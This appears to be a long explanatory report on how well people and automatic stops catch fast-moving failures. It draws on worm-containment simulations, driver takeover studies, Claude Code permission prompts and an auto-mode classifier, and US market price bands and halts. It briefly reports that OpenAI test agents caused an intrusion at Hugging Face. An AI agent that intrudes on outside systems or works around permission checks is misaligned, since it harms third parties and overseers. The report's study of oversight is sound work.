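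Filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18 percent against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, even when they responded in under a second. The filters left only about 1 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines open. Blocking most paths only slows a worm, and a fast enough one can still spread widely within a day. If a defence has gaps, responding faster eventually stops helping, and only closing the gaps can improve it further.

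Protecting only the best-connected points doesn't work in every network. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that stopping a virus that spreads through email contacts in one company department would require protecting about 87 percent of users, starting with the best connected. In such a network, a rate limit on every machine may be more practical than strong protection at a few points.

The simulation's simplifications could make the required response times too short or too long. Its worm doubles about every 14 minutes, compared with about 37 for the real Code Red, so it requires a faster response. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* (2004) similarly found, from users' actual contact lists, that a messaging worm would spread more slowly and less widely than an earlier study had predicted. On the other hand, the ideal case assumes that every machine learns of an infection at the same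 moment.

Moore and colleagues also took the response time as given and did not model how a detector would achieve it. They counted infections but not the legitimate traffic that a mistaken filter would block. Their results therefore show how fast a defence must be, but not how many false trips an operator would have to accept to reach that speed.

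## Experiments on people who must take over from automation

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why that person is often badly prepared. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, which tend to be the hard ones, to the operator. The operator also gets little practice. Someone with experience can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

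The operator also lacks a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time for this. More reliable automation makes these problems worse because takeovers become rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

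### How long drivers take

Most measurements come from cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself in some conditions, during which the driver can read or watch a film, but it signals the driver to take over when it meets something it can't handle. Takeover time usually runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of its abilities.

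*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Mean takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds across experiments and ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows the average effect of changing one condition at a time.

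| Comparison | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

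The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers who have more time tend to use it, so these figures partly measure how fast people choose to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the urgency by telling 26 people in a simulator, driving at 70 miles an hour, to take over only when they felt safe. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The longest, enough to travel half a mile at that speed, came from a driver who wasn't reading.

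In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned against using times from emergency experiments to design ordinary handovers. A lead time as short as seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when they don't need to.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers who were reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If those times followed a log-normal curve, which has this kind of tail, one driver in 20 would need more than about 7 seconds, and one in 100 more than 9.6. A common time budget in such experiments is seven seconds,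 almost twice these drivers' average, but about one in 20 would still have no time left to steer around an obstacle.

The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, on average about 6 seconds more than drivers took to respond. With even longer budgets, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Takeovers on real roads look faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' test drivers were probably this fast because they were watching the road. An ordinary owner might well be slower than the people in the simulators, since an owner might go months without a takeover request, while Eriksson and Stanton's participants received one every 30 to 45 seconds.

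### Control before understanding

A driver may brake before understanding the traffic, and a pilot may likewise take the controls before understanding what has gone wrong. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, probably because ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. Within two seconds, one of the pilots announced that he had the controls. The crew never worked out what was wrong, the pilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later.

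Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people video clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge each car's speed relative to their own. Their placements stopped getting more accurate once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

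Drivers can take longer still to regain steady control. In the simulator experiment reported in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. Their steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

The trading firm's program sends 200 orders a second, so even a quick human response would allow many mistaken purchases.

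| What the person has done | Time taken | Orders sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Made a first steering or braking input | 2.7 seconds on average | 540 |
| Grasped where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | 1,400 to 2,400 |
| Judged how fast they are moving | 20 seconds or more | 4,000 or more |
| Steadied the car in its lane | 35 to 40 seconds | 7,000 to 8,000 |
| Got a feel for the state of a process plant | 15 to 30 minutes | 180,000 to 360,000 |

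Nuclear designers allow for the slowest of these times. Their safety analyses commonly don't rely on anything operators do in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, although the interval varies with the country and the type of action. Operators may act sooner, but automatic systems must be able to keep the reactor safe until then without their help. Under such a rule, steam generators that could boil dry in two or three minutes, like those at Three Mile Island, would need automatic protection.

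The convention avoids the mistake of designing for the average person, but plant owners have to pay for equipment that can work without operator action for half an hour. It also does not prevent operators from doing harm during that time, as those at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling.

### Watching for rare faults

Most drivers in these experiments received a request to take over. If automation fails without one, the person must first notice the failure. In a 1997 simulator experiment by Neville Stanton and colleagues, more than a third of drivers failed to regain control when their adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stopped working properly. Mark Young and Stanton later found that drivers using adaptive cruise control took 2.1 seconds to brake in an emergency, and 2.5 seconds if the car also steered itself. In other studies,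 drivers took about one second in ordinary driving.

Psychologists use the word vigilance for the ability to keep watching something that rarely changes. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also advised against creating artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

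Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1997 ice on the wings made Comair Flight 3272 roll to the left near Detroit, and the autopilot kept correcting to the right. The crew received no warning until the aircraft had rolled 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnected. The roll reached 140 degrees within two seconds, and the aircraft crashed. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements, so that people learn of a problem while the automation can still correct it.

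People who do have something to check may still accept what the automation proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, originally asked the user to approve each potentially risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people make these decisions.

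Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

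Auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each command, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same 1,053 commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People were also a weaker backup than their overall score implies. They caught 5 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed and 15 percent of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, or 14 percent. This suggests that the commands that got past the classifier also tended to look harmless to people.

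The testers had less reason to be careful than real users do, because their own projects weren't at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they leave out false trips, the safe commands that a person or the classifier would have blocked. Even with these limitations, the gap is too large for a tired reviewer to seem an adequate final safeguard.

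### Approving and interrupting in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one command in a thousand were dangerous, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. How they avoid the prompts is more revealing, and it follows the drift that Rasmussen described in industry. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had set standing permissions for system commands, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

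Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. An earlier Anthropic study, as Blockchain News describes it, found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or automatic approval may have left more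 for them to correct. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came before any harm.

People can also fail to stop something even when they have the skill, the information and a clear rule. Airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed, height and alignment as it comes in to land. An approach outside those limits is called unstable, and the crew must perform a go-around, which means climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) puts unstable approaches at about 4 percent of the total, and the share of those that end in a go-around at only around 3 percent. Crews therefore continue about 97 percent of the approaches that the rule requires them to abandon.

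Experience gives pilots little reason to abandon unstable approaches, just as it can make cutting a spare reviewer look right. If continuing an unstable approach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an accident, a pilot who does so eight times a year for 30 years has about a 98 percent chance of avoiding an accident.

Going around also carries risks. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* describes the failure to go around as the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but says airlines must understand the risks of the manoeuvre before they encourage pilots to go around more often.

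Sometimes nobody uses a stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat while riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Some riders were willing to help, since two had tried to pull him free. The case was unusual, and the paper cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, suspending flight operations is part of everyone's job.

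### What people can do at machine speed

People sometimes catch what automation misses. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Perez also describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later. Hugging Face's security staff worked with AI agents, so the case supports keeping people involved but not relying on them alone. Bainbridge argues more generally that people are needed because written procedures can't cover every possible fault.

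How much people can contribute depends mainly on how much time they have. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they find out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

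So nobody at the trading firm could usefully approve 200 orders a second, even without a queue. But a person could set a limit before the market opens on how much the program may spend per minute, and a circuit breaker could enforce it. After a halt, someone could check the data supplier's prices before letting the program trade again. Someone could also compare the program's results from month to month and notice that its purchases have gradually become riskier, which might never trip the breaker.

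People also seem to examine a whole plan more critically than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans are dangerous. But a plan arrives before the work starts and shows how the steps fit together, so a reviewer has the time and context to object.

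If most halts are false trips, people can end up authorising restarts as automatically as they approve commands. Making the requests rare and explaining what led to them helps. Auto mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how many decisions a person has to make. But by then the user may not have been following the work, and faces the same problem as Bainbridge's operator arriving at an alarm. A short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier stopped it would be more useful than another approval button.

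## Market records: what price bands and trading halts did

US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 10,763 times in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The committee represents the exchanges and runs the US system of price bands, called limit-up/limit-down (LULD). Market records cover large sums, borrowed positions and trading programs that react within milliseconds, all of which the laboratory experiments left out.

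### How the US rules work

Under the LULD Plan, each share has a price band around a reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5 percent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the 5 percent bands double for the last 25 minutes of the day. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change.

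Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $40 and a fund starts selling it heavily at 11:00.

| Time | What happens | What traders can do |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The band runs from $38 to $42. | Trade at any price within the band. |
| 11:02:00 | The best bid drops to $37.90, while the lowest offer is $38.20. | Buy at $38.20, but not sell to the $37.90 bid. |
| 11:02:10 | The lowest offer reaches $38, which starts a 15-second "limit state". | Trade only at $38. |
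| 11:02:25 | Shares are still on offer at $38, so the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause. | Enter and cancel orders. |
| 11:07:25 | An auction reopens trading at $37, the new reference price. | Trade between $35.15 and $38.85. |

If, within the 15 seconds, buyers had taken all the shares on offer at $38 or the sellers had withdrawn them, trading would not have paused. The limit state is meant to deal with a momentary shortage of buyers, and the pause with larger changes in value, so the auction can set a price outside the old band.

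Because the reference price follows the market, a band limits how fast a price moves but not how far. By a rough calculation, a share that falls 1.5 percent a minute stays just inside a 5 percent band and loses about a quarter of its value in 20 minutes. The trading firm that mistook cents for dollars would soon have pushed this share up to $42. If enough investors were willing to sell at that price, no pause would follow, and the firm could keep buying as the average and the band slowly rose.

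A separate rule halts the whole market. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that trading in all shares and options stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., and each can occur only once a day. A 20 percent fall at any time closes the market until the next day.

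ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major exchanges are adding a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for this session. The bands are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. For most shares, they extend from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. A share that closes at $50 and slips to $45 in the evening can trade between $36 and $60 all night.

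A share that reaches the limit of its overnight band is not paused automatically, although its main exchange can halt trading in it until the session ends. The overnight bands stop at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, and the ordinary bands don't start until 9:30. The overnight bands are wide, so they prevent absurd prices but would still let a faulty program pay $59 for a $50 share. Few investors may be awake to trade against the program, since overnight trading made up only 0.8 percent of total trading in the second quarter of 2026.

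### From single-share breakers to bands

The bands were a response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The recovery began after a five-second pause in index futures trading. Over 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

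*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by SEC staff, describes the first remedy. From June 2010, a share stopped trading for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Because this breaker responded to completed trades, one mistaken trade could halt a share. The price bands, which exchanges phased in from April 2013, respond to bids and offers instead and block trades at prices outside them.

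| Average number of pauses a day | Single-share breakers, December 2012 to April 2013 | Bands, May to August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies and heavily traded funds | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| All other shares and funds | 0.49 | 29.19 |

The new design roughly halved pauses for large companies but multiplied them sixtyfold for everything else. Moise and Flaherty suggest that the bands were too narrow for some of these shares and that many reference prices were wrong. If a share had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a rarely traded share is worth $10, with a bid of $9.90 and a carelessly priced offer of $20. The midpoint is $14.95, and even a 20 percent band around that would block trades at $10.

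The timing of the pauses also suggests a fault in the rules. At that time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and narrowed at 9:45. In the smaller shares and funds, 36 percent of pauses came between 9:45 and 9:50, about 1 percent of the trading day. Nothing about the companies had changed at 9:45, so many of these pauses were probably false trips.

The 15-second limit state worked better. Among large companies and heavily traded funds, only about 9 percent of limit states in 2014 lasted the full 15 seconds. In the other group 0.2 percent did, although bad reference prices probably caused many of that group's limit states.

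When large companies' shares did pause, the price move usually reversed. In 2014, the price returned to its earlier range within a minute of reopening after 87 percent of pauses. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise found reversals in 76 to 79 percent of cases in the first four months of 2020. She concludes that most halts resulted from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than news. The reversals don't show whether the halts were useful, because the price would have recovered whether the pause gave buyers time to arrive or they were about to arrive anyway.

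The bands were also supposed to reduce clearly erroneous trades, which exchanges cancel afterwards. Moise and Flaherty used all cancelled trades as a rough measure and found no overall reduction compared with the single-share breakers. Cancellations fell in the first phase, when only large companies and heavily traded funds had bands, but they also fell among securities without bands, so the bands can't be the whole explanation. In the second phase, cancellations rose above the earlier level. The bands miss some errors partly because, for higher-priced shares, they can be wider than the limits exchanges use to decide which trades to cancel.

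### The morning of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015 US share prices fell sharply at the open, and the bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, an average of nearly three each. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This becomes risky when some of the holdings stop trading, because nobody knows exactly what the fund is worth. Moise cites that day as an example of halts disrupting this kind of trading.

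Reopening at a bad price could then cause further pauses. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40, but too few buyers take part in its reopening auction and it reopens at $30. With a 5 percent band, its price can rise only to $31.50 before it risks pausing again.

The exchanges made several changes after that morning. Since 2016, the first reference price for a share with no opening trade has been the previous day's closing price. Until a 2017 amendment, other markets could resume trading in a share ten minutes after a pause began, even if its main exchange had not reopened it. Now they wait for the main exchange. If a technical fault stops the main exchange from reopening the share, the next reference price is the edge of the band that the share had reached. On some exchanges, the reopening auction must produce a price within set limits. If it can't, the exchange widens the limits and tries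 again five minutes later. In February 2020 the exchanges stopped using wider bands at the open, so the bands no longer narrow suddenly at 9:45.

The number of limit states fell from about 960,000 in less than four months of 2014 to 97,195 in the whole of 2025. Better reference prices probably explain much of the drop. Pauses did not become rarer, and they averaged 43 a day in 2025. About 65 percent of them were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The LULD Operating Committee sees no need to adjust the daytime bands, though its members are judging their own system. The bands also depend on the computers that calculate them, and in 2024 faulty bands caused pauses.

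### What happens after a pause

Hautsch and Horvath used records of traders' orders to study trading pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq. They found that pauses helped traders find a new price, but that afterwards volatility was higher and the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer) was wider.

Part of the explanation may be that traders cancel old orders and submit new ones during a halt, as they did in a study by Corwin and Lipson that Moise and Flaherty summarise. Spreads were wide just after trading resumed because traders were protecting themselves against further large moves.

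Researchers disagree about how long a pause should last. Researchers in Frankfurt compared two European trading venues, and their results support shorter interruptions and narrower price ranges. But Christie and colleagues found that on Nasdaq in 1997 and 1998, shares that reopened the morning after a halt were less volatile and cheaper to trade than shares that reopened after five minutes. Both results may be right, because a company announcement can take hours to digest, while a brief shortage of buyers may pass within a minute. In Magnani and Munro's experiment, a pause helped when players learned something useful during it.

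A breaker can also change behaviour on days when it never fires. According to the same review, Brogaard and Roshak found that the single-share breakers reduced extreme price movements between 2009 and 2012, but made prices less efficient, meaning slower to reflect what investors knew. This is some of the better evidence that halts work as intended, because it covers crashes that were prevented as well as those that were interrupted.

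Many exchanges outside the United States use fixed daily limits instead of moving bands. Studies found that such limits reduced volatility in Korea, but not in Tokyo or Athens, where they delayed prices' move to their new level. In Kuala Lumpur, even a 30 percent limit delayed the arrival of informed traders and worsened the imbalance between buyers and sellers. These results don't apply directly to the US bands, because a fixed limit can hold a price back for the rest of the day, while a US pause normally lasts five minutes.

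### Three disputed cases

Market-wide halts provide the best-known evidence on the magnet effect, the suspected rush to trade before a halt. China introduced a market-wide breaker in early January 2016. A 5 percent fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index fell to both levels on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the breaker. The US halts of 1997 and 2020 are a useful comparison.

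| | United States, 27 October 1997 | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | 30 minutes after a 4.5 percent fall | 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall | 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall |
| Next threshold | 7 percent, for an hour | 7 percent, for the rest of the day | 13 percent, for 15 minutes |
| Days with a first halt | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Days that reached the next threshold | 1 | 2 | 0 |

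China's thresholds were so close together that a second halt was likely even if traders did not rush to sell before it. If prices follow a simple random walk with a daily volatility of 5 percent, a market that reopens after a 5 percent fall with the whole day left has about a two-in-three chance of reaching China's second threshold of 7 percent. Under the same assumptions, a market that reopens after a 7 percent fall has only about a one-in-five chance of reaching the second US threshold of 13 percent. Two closures in China and no second halt in the United States are therefore close to what the thresholds alone would produce.

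The speed of the Chinese falls is harder to explain this way. On both days the index lost the remaining two points within about ten minutes of reopening. Under the same assumptions, that would happen less than one time in 20. Investors may have rushed to sell before the market closed for the day. But the halt had held up 15 minutes of selling, and that backlog would push prices down quickly even if nobody feared the second threshold. The same doubt applies to 1997. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that buyers' and sellers' orders remained available until the first halt and disappeared once it began, and they concluded that traders had sped up as a halt became more likely.

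The four US halts occurred on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes a study of them by a working group of exchanges and industry advisers. After each halt, the index fell further, to between 8 and 12.2 percent below the previous close, but did not reach 13 percent. The group concluded that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds and that there was no magnet effect.

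This is weak evidence because a magnet effect at the 7 percent threshold would appear before the halt, not after it. Between the introduction of the bands and the study, the index fell by 6 percent on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall by 7 percent. A random walk with 5 percent volatility and most of the day left would also fall that additional point more than 80 percent of the time, so this pattern could occur without a magnet effect.

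A study by the exchanges' trade association, announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (World Federation of Exchanges, 2022), found no sign of a rush to trade just before the halts. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading right before the halts, and that afterwards selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Chen and colleagues, whose model predicts a magnet effect, interpret the evidence the opposite way.

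The choice of measure could explain this disagreement. Ordinary volatility may stay level as a threshold approaches while sudden jumps become more likely. A study of average price movements could then miss a magnet effect that a study of jumps would find. Traders who stop placing aggressive orders may also be leaving the market rather than staying calm, and with fewer buyers, even a modest sale moves the price further.

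Where and when researchers look also matters. Three of the four halts came at or shortly after the opening, one of them just one second after. Anyone in a hurry to sell on those mornings would have done so before the opening, in early share trading or in futures. On the days with halts, early trading in the largest S&P 500 fund was five to nine times its January level. Futures had their own overnight limit of 5 percent, which may have delayed some selling until the share market opened.

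The length of the closure may reconcile the US and Chinese cases. In Chen and colleagues' example, the effect depends on the market closing for the rest of the day, as it did in China at 7 percent. The US halts lasted 15 minutes, so investors had less to lose by waiting. Traders could therefore have rushed in China but not in the United States, consistent with the theory. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee proposed that the SEC raise the first US halt from 7 to 10 percent because selling pressure in China had increased near 7, but the SEC kept the existing threshold.

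### Why there is no clean comparison

Halts happen only on abnormal days, so a halted market can't be compared with an ordinary one. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962. The SEC acknowledged that this makes it hard to establish how market-wide halts affect volatility. It judged the evidence on whether the March 2020 halts calmed the market inconclusive, but found no sign that they had done harm. Volatility fell after trading resumed, but it might have fallen anyway, because US shares are usually most volatile at the open and become less so as the day goes on.

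A market-wide halt also leaves no similar US shares trading at the same time for comparison. The exchanges' trade association compared companies just inside the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. Both groups were halted, so this comparison tests the effect of index membership, not the effect of the halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and spreads rose immediately after the March 2020 halts. Trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Whether the halts worked therefore depends on whether the goal was to calm the market within minutes or to bring buyers back.

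Pauses in single shares are common enough to study statistically, but studying them raises a similar problem. Moise compared shares that reached or crossed the edge of their price bands and then halted with shares that did so without halting, and found wider spreads among those that halted. However, a share usually avoids a halt because someone trades with the waiting orders within 15 seconds. The shares that halted may have had fewer willing traders from the start, and might have had wider spreads even without the halt.

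A better test would halt a random selection of the shares that reach a threshold, as Ackert and colleagues did in the laboratory. Regulators are unlikely to do this during a crash, but introducing rules in stages is a practical substitute. The staged introduction of the bands revealed that cancelled trades also fell among shares without bands, which a before-and-after comparison would not have shown.

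### What halts cost

Pauses in single shares take up almost no trading time, though they fall in the minutes when investors most want to trade. At five minutes each, the 10,763 pauses of 2025 add up to about 900 hours. Roughly 10,800 securities traded for six and a half hours a day on 250 days, so the pauses took up about 0.005 percent of the available time.

An investor who must repay a loan can't sell a paused share, and may have to sell something else or accept a worse price later. Draus and van Achter, cited by Moise and Flaherty, object that a breaker triggered by price blocks people who genuinely need cash along with those who are panicking. A five-minute pause is a short wait for most people, but when China's market closed within half an hour of opening on 7 January 2016, investors who needed cash had to wait until the next day.

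Fixed daily limits can delay a price change for much longer. Suppose bad news cuts a share's value from $100 to $70 and the exchange limits falls to 10 percent a day. The price can drop only to $90, then $81, then $72.90, and reaches $70 on the fourth day. Until then, anyone who buys pays too much, and most holders can't sell because few people will buy at those prices. In the 1987 crash, halts in Tel Aviv reduced the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening but did not stop the overall decline.

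Halts also affect markets that stay open. Jiang and colleagues found that when trading in one share halted, spreads widened and volume rose in related shares. Moise found that in early 2020, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had larger sudden price jumps on days when trading halted in more of the index's companies. Most of this link disappeared once she allowed for general market volatility. The remainder was still statistically significant, which fits the idea that traders struggle to price a fund when some of its holdings have stopped trading.

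Even a halt that covers linked markets may not reach them all at once. The four halts in March 2020 worked for more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 types of options. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them. About 4,400 futures and options on futures also traded in the minute after a halt began. Nasdaq has since changed its options systems to respond faster to the halt message.

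## Market records: what deliberate delays cost and gained

A deliberate delay slows every order, so it works without anyone having to detect a fault first. It has no threshold, so it can't trip falsely or give traders a reason to hurry as they near one. But traders bear its cost all the time, which makes that cost easier to measure than the cost of a halt. Economists have compared trading with and without delays in several countries.

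Most of the delays studied last a few thousandths of a second or less. Exchanges introduced them to protect slower programs from faster ones, not to give people time to think.

### Why microseconds are worth money

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker (a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell) is offering a share at $40. Stock-index futures jump in Chicago, and every firm watching can tell that the share is now worth $40.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer while four other firms send orders to buy at $40. If all five are equally fast, each message is equally likely to arrive first, so four times out of five the market maker sells at $40 and the buyer makes 5 cents a share.

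Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on continuous trading itself. However fast firms become, one still acts first on news that all of them can see, so each keeps paying for microwave links and faster hardware. Market makers recover their losses by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices, at other investors' expense.

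Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all the trades at the single price that balances supply and demand. A firm that is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the market maker gains from its lead only if the news arrives just before the interval ends, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise the market maker has time to cancel. Even if it doesn't cancel, the other firms have to compete on price. A bid of $40.01 loses to a bid of $40.04, so the price rises close to $40.05 and the market maker loses very little.

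### What the races cost other traders

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers can't see who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including the failures, for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

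Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner's median lead over the first loser was 46 microseconds, and the most common lead was 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

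The average race was worth only about £2. Averaged over all the trading outside races, the winners' profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $53 per $1 million traded. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading 17 percent cheaper. This assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving.

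"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races to trade on outdated prices are worth about £60 million a year in the UK stock market and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain because it applies British rates to other countries. It also ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

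Such small margins also put careful firms at a disadvantage. If a firm added a 50-microsecond check, such as comparing each order with a spending limit, it would lose more than half of the races it now wins. If the market instead held an auction every tenth of a second, the same check would put it at almost no disadvantage.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a smaller change that delays incoming orders but keeps trading continuous. The US exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that slows them by 350 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink, as IEX told regulators. The delay helps because IEX's own computer updates the prices of some waiting orders without going through the coil, so the old price is gone by the time a fast trader's order comes out. If the coil slowed every message equally, the same firm would still win each race, slightly later.

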